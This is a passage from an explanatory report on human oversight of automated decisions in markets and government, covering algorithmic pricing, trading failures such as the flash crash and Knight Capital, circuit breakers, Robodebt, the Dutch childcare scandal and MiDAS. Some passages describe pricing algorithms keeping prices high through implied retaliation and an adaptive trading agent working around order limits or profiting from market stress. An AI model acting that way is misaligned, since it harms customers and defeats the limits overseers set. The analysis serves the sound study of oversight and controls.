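Suppose a manager at the first shop has to approve every price. The algorithm proposes to keep the mixer at €100. Its report shows that the mixer costs €60, that the competitor charges €100, and that a cut to €80 would bring in €480 today but only €240 tomorrow. Over two days, the shop would earn €720 by cutting the price and €800 by keeping it at €100. The manager checks the figures, finds them correct and approves the price.

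The manager has done the job well, since the price is above cost, matches the market and serves the owner's chosen goal. A manager at the second shop reads an almost identical report and also approves. Because of the two decisions, 20 customers a day pay €20 more than they otherwise would, and four others go without a mixer. Neither manager can see this in a single file, because the harm comes from how each algorithm would react to the other.

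A suspicious manager would have the ability and authority to intervene, but no incentive. If the manager cut the price and the rival matched it, the shop's daily profit would fall from €400 to €240, and the owner would probably ask why. Competition law also provides little help, because it mainly prohibits agreements between firms, and these two have made none.

An authority with data from both shops could look for a pattern in which every price cut leads to a short price war, after which prices return to their old level. It could also ask a shop to run its algorithm against a simulated rival that never retaliates. If the algorithm then charged €80, the authority would know that the threat of retaliation had been keeping the price up. Finding someone to run such tests matters more here than adding another approver inside the firm.

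### Payments, interest rates and taxes

Trials of AI agents that set policy have so far taken place in simulations. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, published a test of an AI agent that manages a bank's cash during the day. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, treats this work as part of a shift from models that produce information to models that make a sequence of decisions.

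Banks send each other large payments all day from a limited pool of money. A bank that pays everything at once may have nothing left when an urgent payment arrives, while one that waits too long delays its customers' payments. In a 2025 test, Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai described such situations to one of ChatGPT's reasoning models. The researchers set three objectives: keep a reserve, put urgent payments first, and balance speed against the use of cash. Without special training, the model recommended roughly what a prudent cash manager would do.

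The test covered a few simplified situations, moved no real money and examined only one bank's decisions. Caution at one bank can cause delays at others. Suppose two banks each owe the other €10 million. Each has €12 million and an agent that keeps at least €5 million in reserve. Neither agent pays until money comes in, so both payments wait, although the banks could settle them immediately by paying at the same time. Each bank's treasurer would see an agent sensibly protecting its reserve. A payment system that matched the two debts would solve the problem, but a more capable agent at one bank might not, as with the mixers.

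Researchers have also used language models to simulate interest-rate committees. Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair (2025) gave each agent the background and past views of a member of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, along with economic data, and had the agents discuss the July 2025 decision. When the researchers added political pressure, the simulated members disagreed more.

The researchers were trying to imitate the committee rather than choose a good interest rate, so a faithful simulation would also copy the committee's mistakes. It could still help a central bank rehearse a difficult meeting or explore how members might respond to a surprising inflation figure. To judge whether such agents should set rates, researchers would need to compare the inflation and unemployment that follow from different rates, but they cannot rerun a real economy.

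The *AI Economist* (2022), by Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues, let an AI system design tax policy in a simulated economy. Workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income, while an AI planner set the tax rate for each income bracket. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error, so the workers changed their behaviour whenever the planner changed the taxes. The learned taxes balanced equality and productivity better than a leading formula from tax theory, even though some workers learned to lower their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes.

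The system is old by the standards of AI research, and it simulated only a handful of workers, who had no pensions, employers or accountants. A newer model could run a much richer simulation, but people would still have to choose the planner's objective. In one version, the researchers told it to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Suppose low taxes give productivity of 100 and equality of 0.5, for a score of 50, and higher taxes give 80 and 0.7, for a score of 56. The planner will choose the higher taxes. If the researchers had squared productivity to give it twice the weight, the scores would be 5,000 and 4,480, and the planner would choose the lower taxes. A parliament that used such a system would therefore settle much of its tax policy when it approved the formula, before seeing any proposed tax rates.

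## What automated trading shows about control at machine speed

Share trading has the longest record of software making economic decisions too fast for people to review individually. Around 2000, people executed most US share trades on an exchange floor or over the telephone. By 2010, automated systems executed nearly all of them, and the fastest exchanges could accept an order, carry it out and reply in less than a thousandth of a second. Schapiro (2010) described this change in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, given to the US Senate as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. Some firms could send many thousands of orders a second. If a person needed ten seconds to approve each order, a firm sending 5,000 a second would need 50,000 approvers.

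### Limits in place of approvals

Trading firms and exchanges instead rely mostly on limits that people set in advance and software enforces, which is a form of human-in-command. A pre-trade check examines each order before it reaches the exchange, and might reject any order worth more than €1 million or priced more than 5% away from the last trade. But 500 orders of €900,000 could each pass that check, so a position limit caps the total a firm can hold. A shutdown function cancels a firm's waiting orders and stops it from sending more. Exchanges add trading halts, which stop all trading in a share or the whole market after a large price move.

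Someone still has to set the limits. A tight limit blocks sensible trades on busy days, so traders press for a looser one, which may fail to stop trades made in error.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report by staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator on what followed.

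| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund company's selling program starts |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini has fallen 5.1%, and less than 1% of the morning's volume of buy orders remains. The exchange pauses trading in it |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
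| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would sell about 900 in the next. If its sales alarmed other traders and volume rose to 40,000, it would sell 3,600. But high volume did not mean many willing buyers, because fast trading firms were largely passing the same contracts among themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at the best price ahead of slower traders.

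The fund company's staff had chosen the program and its settings, and they could watch the price fall. According to the official report, the company had once spread a similar sale over more than five hours, using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. This time the sale took about 20 minutes. A limit on price or speed would have slowed it without anyone having to react.

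An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in the E-mini. For five seconds traders could place or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them, and buyers returned. The pause did not cover individual shares. Many firms that normally buy and sell those shares had automatic pauses of their own, which protected each firm but left the market with so few buyers that some shares sold for a penny.

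The exchanges later cancelled the 20,000 most extreme trades, using a cut-off of 60% from the earlier price. They chose that cut-off after the event, so an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price had to bear the loss.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. In late July 2012 it installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signalled to the old code that an order was complete, and had not retested the code afterwards.

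When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customer trades it had already completed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

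Knight's staff had some warning. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their screen did not display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

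Knight's staff could have disconnected the system, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do so. They tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which started the old code on those servers too. The errors ended only when Knight stopped sending orders.

The account's $2 million limit could have ended the problem almost at once if Knight had connected it to the software that sent the orders. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have reached the limit in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another trading group. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a desk traded on test data by mistake. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send wrong orders.

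### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, but looked at a field that relied on a price feed that was down that morning. The software substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58 million, the number the trader expected. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, adds in its *Final Notice* (2024) that other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

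A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot dismiss. Most were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed all of these. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that a last window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

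| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket as entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks when the trader entered it | $248 billion |
| Blocked on reaching the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Not stopped by any automatic control | about $26 billion |

The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value, but the remaining 6% was still almost 450 times the intended sale. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, including some from orders that the software later suspended. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes.

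The damage would probably have been greater without a program that split the sale into small pieces over the rest of the day. Less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached the program had sold when the trader noticed the mistake. At 9:07, while checking a colleague's work, the trader looked at a risk screen, expecting a position of plus $1.075 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the figure was growing fast. The trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million.

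The people monitoring for errors did not help. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders but passed none on. While Citigroup was selling, that desk searched the news services for the cause of the falling prices. A second team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team's email about the rest arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

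A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. Another control had originally suspended orders in a share after a 5% price move. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that the 5% setting would have significantly reduced the sales.

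The trader missed the error when shown 711 warnings but caught it when a single figure was obviously wrong. Institutions that want people to catch an AI agent's mistakes may therefore do better to show them the total effect of its decisions than to send an alert about each one.

### Rules that make firms set limits

American regulators and exchanges changed several rules within months of the flash crash. Exchanges began halting trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. They also banned the placeholder quotes, such as an offer to buy at a penny, that had produced many of the absurd prices. A later rule blocks trades outside a set price band and pauses trading for five minutes when a threshold is reached, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025).

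US markets adopted a market-wide circuit breaker, which pauses all share trading, after the crash of 1987. It did not trigger on 6 May 2010 because the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, less than the 10% required. Since 2013 the thresholds have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. Each of the first two normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day. The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May, so the current rule would have halted trading.

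The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires each broker to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight had been subject to this rule for about a year when its server failed. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it did not state that the controls complied with the rule. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That was less than 3% of its trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

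Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems, set pre-trade limits and be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and its two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. After the incident that led to the fines, European regulators examined how firms used pre-trade controls. Most firms had these controls, but ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reports in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that practices varied and were not always robust.

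In the briefing, ESMA also treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm sets the price, timing, quantity or any other parameter of an order, even if a trader authorises the order before it goes to the exchange. A firm with a human in the loop therefore still needs automatic limits. The briefing is non-binding guidance for national regulators on what to look for.

### Whether halts calm a market

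A halt gives people time to find out whether a price move reflects real news, and gives buyers time to arrive. Kirilenko and colleagues argue for short pauses, followed by an auction that collects orders and restarts trading at a single price. They point to the five-second pause in the E-mini, after which the price recovered even though the fund company's program was still selling. But that is one case, and nobody can know whether buyers would have returned at the same moment without the pause.

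Critics reply that the prospect of a trading halt can speed up selling. Suppose the market is down 6%, trading will stop at 7%, and a fund needs to raise €10 million by the end of the day. If the fund waits, it may be unable to sell at all, so it sells now and pushes the price closer to the threshold. Other funds sell early for the same reason. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derive it in a formal model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and the market more likely to reach the threshold.

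China's experience in January 2016 fits this theory. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the market fell 5%, triggering the pause, and was down 7% within minutes of reopening. The same thing happened three days later, and the regulator suspended the rule.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the US market reached its 7% threshold on four days. Trading resumed each time after 15 minutes, and the market never fell as far as 13%. The wider gap between the US thresholds may explain the difference from China, where traders had only two percentage points left before the market closed. However, the two markets differed in many other ways, and halts happen on days with alarming news, when prices might have fallen quickly anyway.

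Halting some assets but not others causes its own problems. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. A fund that owns hundreds of shares is hard to value when many of them have stopped trading, and some funds sold that day for far less than their holdings were worth. For the same reason, a firm that pauses one AI agent should check which of its other agents depend on that agent's output.

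### Similar AI systems acting together

A rule to sell assets after a loss looks prudent in each firm's own accounts. Suppose ten funds hold the same shares, and each fund's sales push the price down by another 0.5 percentage points. If each fund has a different threshold for selling, at falls of 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, bad news that lowers the price by 2% makes only the first fund sell. The fall reaches 2.5% and the selling stops. If all ten funds instead use the same model, which sells after a 2% fall, the same news makes them all sell, and the price falls 7% in total. A supervisor at any one fund would see nothing wrong.

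According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, trading algorithms normally buy when prices fall, which steadies the market, but often switch to selling once a trend develops. This can happen without AI, but present-day AI could make it more common if many firms use models with similar training data or buy them from the same few companies. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that this could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way to a shock.

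Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* that AI could either calm a crisis or intensify it. When trouble starts, each bank must decide whether to keep its investments and go on lending, or to sell and hold cash. Staying is the better choice if the others stay, but selling first is better if they are about to sell. AI systems can work out what the others will do much faster than people can. The trouble may pass if they conclude that the others will stay, but if they expect the others to sell, a run that once took days could be over in minutes, before a central bank's committee has had time to meet. Danielsson has therefore proposed that central banks prepare emergency lending that starts automatically under preset conditions, which would be the same kind of limit as a circuit breaker.

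Experiments with language models give some reason to doubt that they will copy other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic studies of herding with AI agents in place of human traders. They found that the agents relied more on their own information and less on what others were doing than people had. Instructions that guided the agents towards maximising profit could still make them herd. Each agent in the experiment also had private information, whereas real trading systems may read the same news and prices and reach the same conclusion without herding.

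There is little direct evidence from real markets so far. The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. Fast turnover can be harmless, but it leaves less time to notice that many funds are selling the same asset.

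A shared supplier also complicates using a shutdown function. ESMA expects a firm to be able to suspend an algorithm bought from another company without that company's consent, which protects the firm if the supplier sends out a faulty update. But if 40 firms received the same update and all switched off their systems within a minute, the market could lose most of its buyers, as it did for individual shares in 2010. A regulator would need to know in advance how many firms depend on each supplier, which no firm can see from its own records.

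### Systems that change after testing

Knight's old code made the same error every time, so a test in 2005 could have found it, but a system that keeps learning may pass a test and behave differently months later. ESMA treats retraining a machine-learning component as a reason to consider testing it again, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. The EU's detailed trading rules do not mention AI, but firms should cover its influence on their algorithms in their yearly self-assessments, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. A system that retrains every week could change many times between those assessments.

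An adaptive agent might also learn to work around a limit. If software rejects orders above €1 million, an agent with a target to buy €50 million may send 51 smaller ones. It need not be trying to deceive anyone, since dividing a large order is normal practice. A limit on the total would still stop it if that limit is in separate software the agent cannot change. The Bank of England's committee raised the more worrying possibility that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act in ways that make stress more likely. No single order would need to break a limit, so regulators would have to look for the pattern across many orders.

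### Decisions without a market price

The Citigroup trader discovered the mistake after 11 minutes because the market repriced the position continuously, but a lender has no such price for its loans. If its AI system approves 400 unsound small-business loans each working day and the first clear signs of trouble take two years to appear, it will have approved about 200,000 by then. Watching losses would therefore be a poor way to control the system, and a rule that stopped lending when defaults rose would act far too late.

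Some of the controls from trading still work for lending. A cap on total lending, or on lending to one industry, limits the damage even when nobody knows that the system is wrong. A bank could also pause approvals automatically if the share of applicants it accepted rose from 60% to 75% in a week. The change would give staff a reason to read some files before any loans defaulted. This check would miss a system that had been wrong from its first day and never changed.

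Correcting an error is harder too. Exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades soon after the flash crash, but a bank that wrongly refuses a bakery a loan cannot give back the two years in which the bakery might have grown. Stopping the system can also cause harm. Most investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a family may be unable to pay its rent if a benefits office halts payments for 15 days. The office would need to plan in advance for a shutdown, for example by arranging to continue last month's payments while officials investigate.

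## Governments that used automated systems to allocate money

Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan ran automated systems that wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing the government money. Courts, parliaments and auditors later investigated and documented in unusual detail what each system did and what officials did alongside it. Only the Dutch system used machine learning. The other two followed fixed rules that a clerk could have applied by hand.

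### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax records the department used covered longer periods. The system spread the income evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported, and the department asked the person to explain any difference. Anyone who could not explain it received a debt, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

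Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in half a year of full-time work, then claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. The system spreads the wages evenly over all 26 fortnights, so it calculates that the student earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and failed to report A$13,000.

The government had hoped to use AI but ruled it out after a unit of the national science agency warned that the data might not be good enough, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. Compliance officers had previously been involved in such cases. The predicted savings depended on reducing or, preferably, removing their role, according to a passage from the later Royal Commission that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

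The department left people to check for themselves whether they owed the debts it claimed. Some had to account for income from as far back as 2010. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so people could not easily tell whether it was wrong.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and recovered about A$751 million. These figures are not an error rate, because when officials recalculated the debts properly, they found that some people did owe money.

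Many people won appeals to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary.

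Outside oversight also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and found that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

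The scheme ended soon after the government's second most senior law officer, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. A 2021 settlement paid victims about A$112 million. Documents that the Royal Commission made public led to a second settlement, which provides up to A$475 million in compensation. The court approved it in June 2026, and the last payments are due by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt has instead cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

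### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance. In 2013 it began scoring applications with a model that learned from experience which ones were likely to be inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the use of this input as racial profiling.

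When the model selected an application, the authority suspended payments without human review, and a civil servant then reviewed the file before anyone was accused of fraud. The civil servant could not see why the score was high, and so could not tell whether it was because of a suspicious invoice or only because the applicant had a foreign passport. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to find fraud.

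Much of the damage came from the rules that applied after the review. The state paid up to 96% of childcare costs for parents with low incomes. For a family whose childcare cost €15,000 a year, the state could pay €14,400 and leave the family to pay €600. If the family paid part of that €600 late, the authority could demand the whole €14,400 back. If the authority had labelled parents as fraudsters and they had to repay more than €3,000, it automatically treated them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and they could not pay in instalments. Civil servants would still have applied these rules even if they had fully understood the model's score.

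The model was therefore only one part of the scandal, as Amnesty acknowledges, and the number of victims does not show how often the model was wrong. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

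Correcting the harm has taken longer than causing it. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery operation, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch lower house. Staff make these decisions, and they have also made many mistakes. They turned away 14,805 parents after an initial check, then recognised them as victims after a fuller assessment. Courts set the recovery agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083.

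The newspaper NRC reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The responsible junior minister calls the report incorrect and incomplete in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The letter says that settling the question would require reassessing every parent, which it rules out. The government still aims to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027.

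### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched its MiDAS system in October 2013. When the system found a discrepancy between an employer's records and a benefit claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as proof of deliberate fraud. It also found fraud if claimants ticked certain answers, even if they wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that the system had no means of judging intent and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

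The penalty could be four times the overpayment. One claimant who did not answer a questionnaire received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. If people did not pay, MiDAS could intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. Some people lost their homes or went bankrupt (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

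Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the often-quoted error rate of 93%, which comes from an early review of only some of the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period. The table gives the results from its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
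|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

By these figures, about 70% of the findings were wrong. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at spotting overpayments than the error rate suggests, but very bad at deciding whether someone had committed fraud.

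Findings that an investigator had handled were about half as likely to be wrong. The investigators' work may explain the difference, but the agency did not choose their cases at random, and those cases may have been stronger from the start. Investigators still missed about 9,900 wrong findings. Staff who decided cases used the same rules as the computer, so both treated a claimant's silence as fraud.

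A consultant had advised the agency to have the system recommend decisions and an examiner review them. Under this plan, the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, but not to agree with it. The consultant also wanted to end a culture in which staff hesitated to accuse people of fraud.

The files do not always show whether a person took part. In one case, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the computer log attributed them to "batch", the label for automatic processing. The log also showed the case moving through several stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

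Claimants had 30 days to protest and could then appeal through several levels up to a state court, but many did not learn of the accusation until after the deadline. Appeals settled 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, so an official who judged MiDAS by its appeals would have missed most of its errors.

The agency stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Its review ended two years later and led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. A $20 million settlement for further losses received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

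### Why fixed rules still matter

Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions are older than AI and include systems that simply calculate a payment from a formula. Robodebt and MiDAS are still useful evidence about oversight because the people involved had the same tasks as people dealing with an AI system. Officials had to notice errors and be willing to act on them, and claimants had to understand an accusation well enough to answer it.

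Fixed rules should also have been easier to oversee. Anyone could see that a person's average income over a year is a poor guide to their income in a particular fortnight, and government lawyers saw the problem before Robodebt began. Making a system easier to understand will not protect people if its managers ignore those who see its flaws.

Robodebt made the same mistake every time, so one tribunal ruling against income averaging should have settled thousands of similar cases. Newer systems such as language models may answer two nearly identical cases differently, so a successful appeal in one may reveal little about the other.

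### Language models in US contract and grant decisions

In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team charged with cutting federal spending. One of its engineers wrote a program that used a language model to identify contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the program had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable".

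The model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It sometimes put a contract's value at $34 million when the real figure was as low as $35,000. The department said that its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, and the engineer said that nobody should simply do what the code recommended. But staff sometimes had only hours to justify keeping a contract in 255 characters or fewer. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, but this count does not show how many the department would have kept without the program.

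At the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and films, DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants. They asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each grant related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. The endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. The team also searched for keywords, so ChatGPT's answers were not the only basis for choosing which grants to cancel.

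The letters to grant holders carried the name of the endowment's acting chair. According to court filings by scholarly associations that sued, the chair had told the DOGE team in an email that the decision was theirs. The people who had written the question for ChatGPT therefore largely controlled the grants, although the chair had formal authority over them. In July 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants to a group of authors, finding that the government had probably violated their freedom of speech.

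Other officials want to use AI to write or remove regulations. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built a tool to help eliminate about half of some 200,000 federal rules, and that the US housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections of regulation. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini model. Staff heard that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department's top lawyer told them the rules needed only to be "good enough".

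US agencies must normally publish a draft rule, consider public comments and give reasons for the final version, which a court can strike down. These steps still apply when a model writes the draft, and an official still has to sign the rule. But drafting is how staff discover that a rule conflicts with another one or cannot work in practice. An official who receives a finished text may never do that thinking, and if AI also summarises the comments, the official may not read the objections either.

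### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, which would become free of corruption.

The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, so a person remained answerable for whatever it did. The announcement is therefore poor evidence that a machine had gained authority over procurement. The government did not explain at the time who would check Diella's decisions or how it would prevent people from manipulating them.

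In December 2025, a court placed the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging. The allegations concerned people, not the AI system, but they point to a weakness in the plan. The people who write the requirements for each tender and choose how to score the bids can still be bribed, even if the software cannot. If a ministry asks for a machine that only one company makes, a system that correctly applies the requirements will award that company the contract.

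### Whether requiring human oversight makes things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make a bad system easier to adopt. Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some prohibit decisions made by a machine alone, some stress that officials may depart from its recommendations, and others require meaningful human input.

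Green starts from evidence that people are generally bad at correcting algorithms, which many of the experiments and field studies of overrides support. If overseers cannot correct a system's mistakes, a policy that relies on them offers false reassurance, and an agency can introduce a flawed system by promising that a person will check it. When the system then causes harm, responsibility can fall on the official who approved the decision instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that built it.

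Instead of trusting individual reviewers, Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. In Michigan, the agency would have had to test whether examiners could distinguish fraud from an honest mistake using a multiple-choice form, which would probably have exposed the problem before the agency sent any letters.

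The Dutch case supports Green's claim about false reassurance, because a civil servant's review of the files did little to protect parents. His claim about blame fits these scandals less well. Robodebt had few front-line reviewers to blame, and the investigations concentrated on ministers and senior officials. In Michigan, hardly anyone was personally liable. Two of the MiDAS contractors argued that the claimants' injuries could not be traced to them. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims because no clearly established law prohibited the procedures in those cases.

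Defenders of individual review reply that it has purposes besides correcting a machine's errors. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people need a way to challenge decisions about themselves, alongside wider regulation of the systems. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Kaminski and Nicholson Price add that a person may be there to give reasons, treat someone with dignity, accept responsibility or slow a process down. They agree with Green that adding a person without deciding on that person's role often fails.

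Robodebt also shows that oversight by institutions can fail. The scheme went through two departments, the Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and some of them received false or incomplete information. Tribunal members, who dealt with individual claimants and had no budget target to meet, recognised the problem years before the government backed down.

Individual and institutional review can therefore support each other if agencies have to learn from individual cases. A law could require an agency that loses several appeals on the same ground either to challenge the ruling in a higher court or to suspend the practice for everyone. Under such a law, Robodebt might have ended in 2017. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal and ruled against Robodebt debts that year, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since the scandal give individuals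 better protection but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose a benefits agency can choose between two systems for 100,000 decisions. The first is right 95% of the time but gives no reasons, so nobody can appeal effectively and its 5,000 errors remain. The second explains each decision but is right 92% of the time, so it makes 8,000 errors, half of them against the claimant. If 80% of those 4,000 claimants appeal and win, 4,800 errors remain, fewer than with the first system. But if only 7% appeal, as in Michigan, 7,720 remain even if every appeal succeeds. Reasons and appeals can make up for lower accuracy, but only if people receive the letter explaining the decision, understand it and have time to respond.

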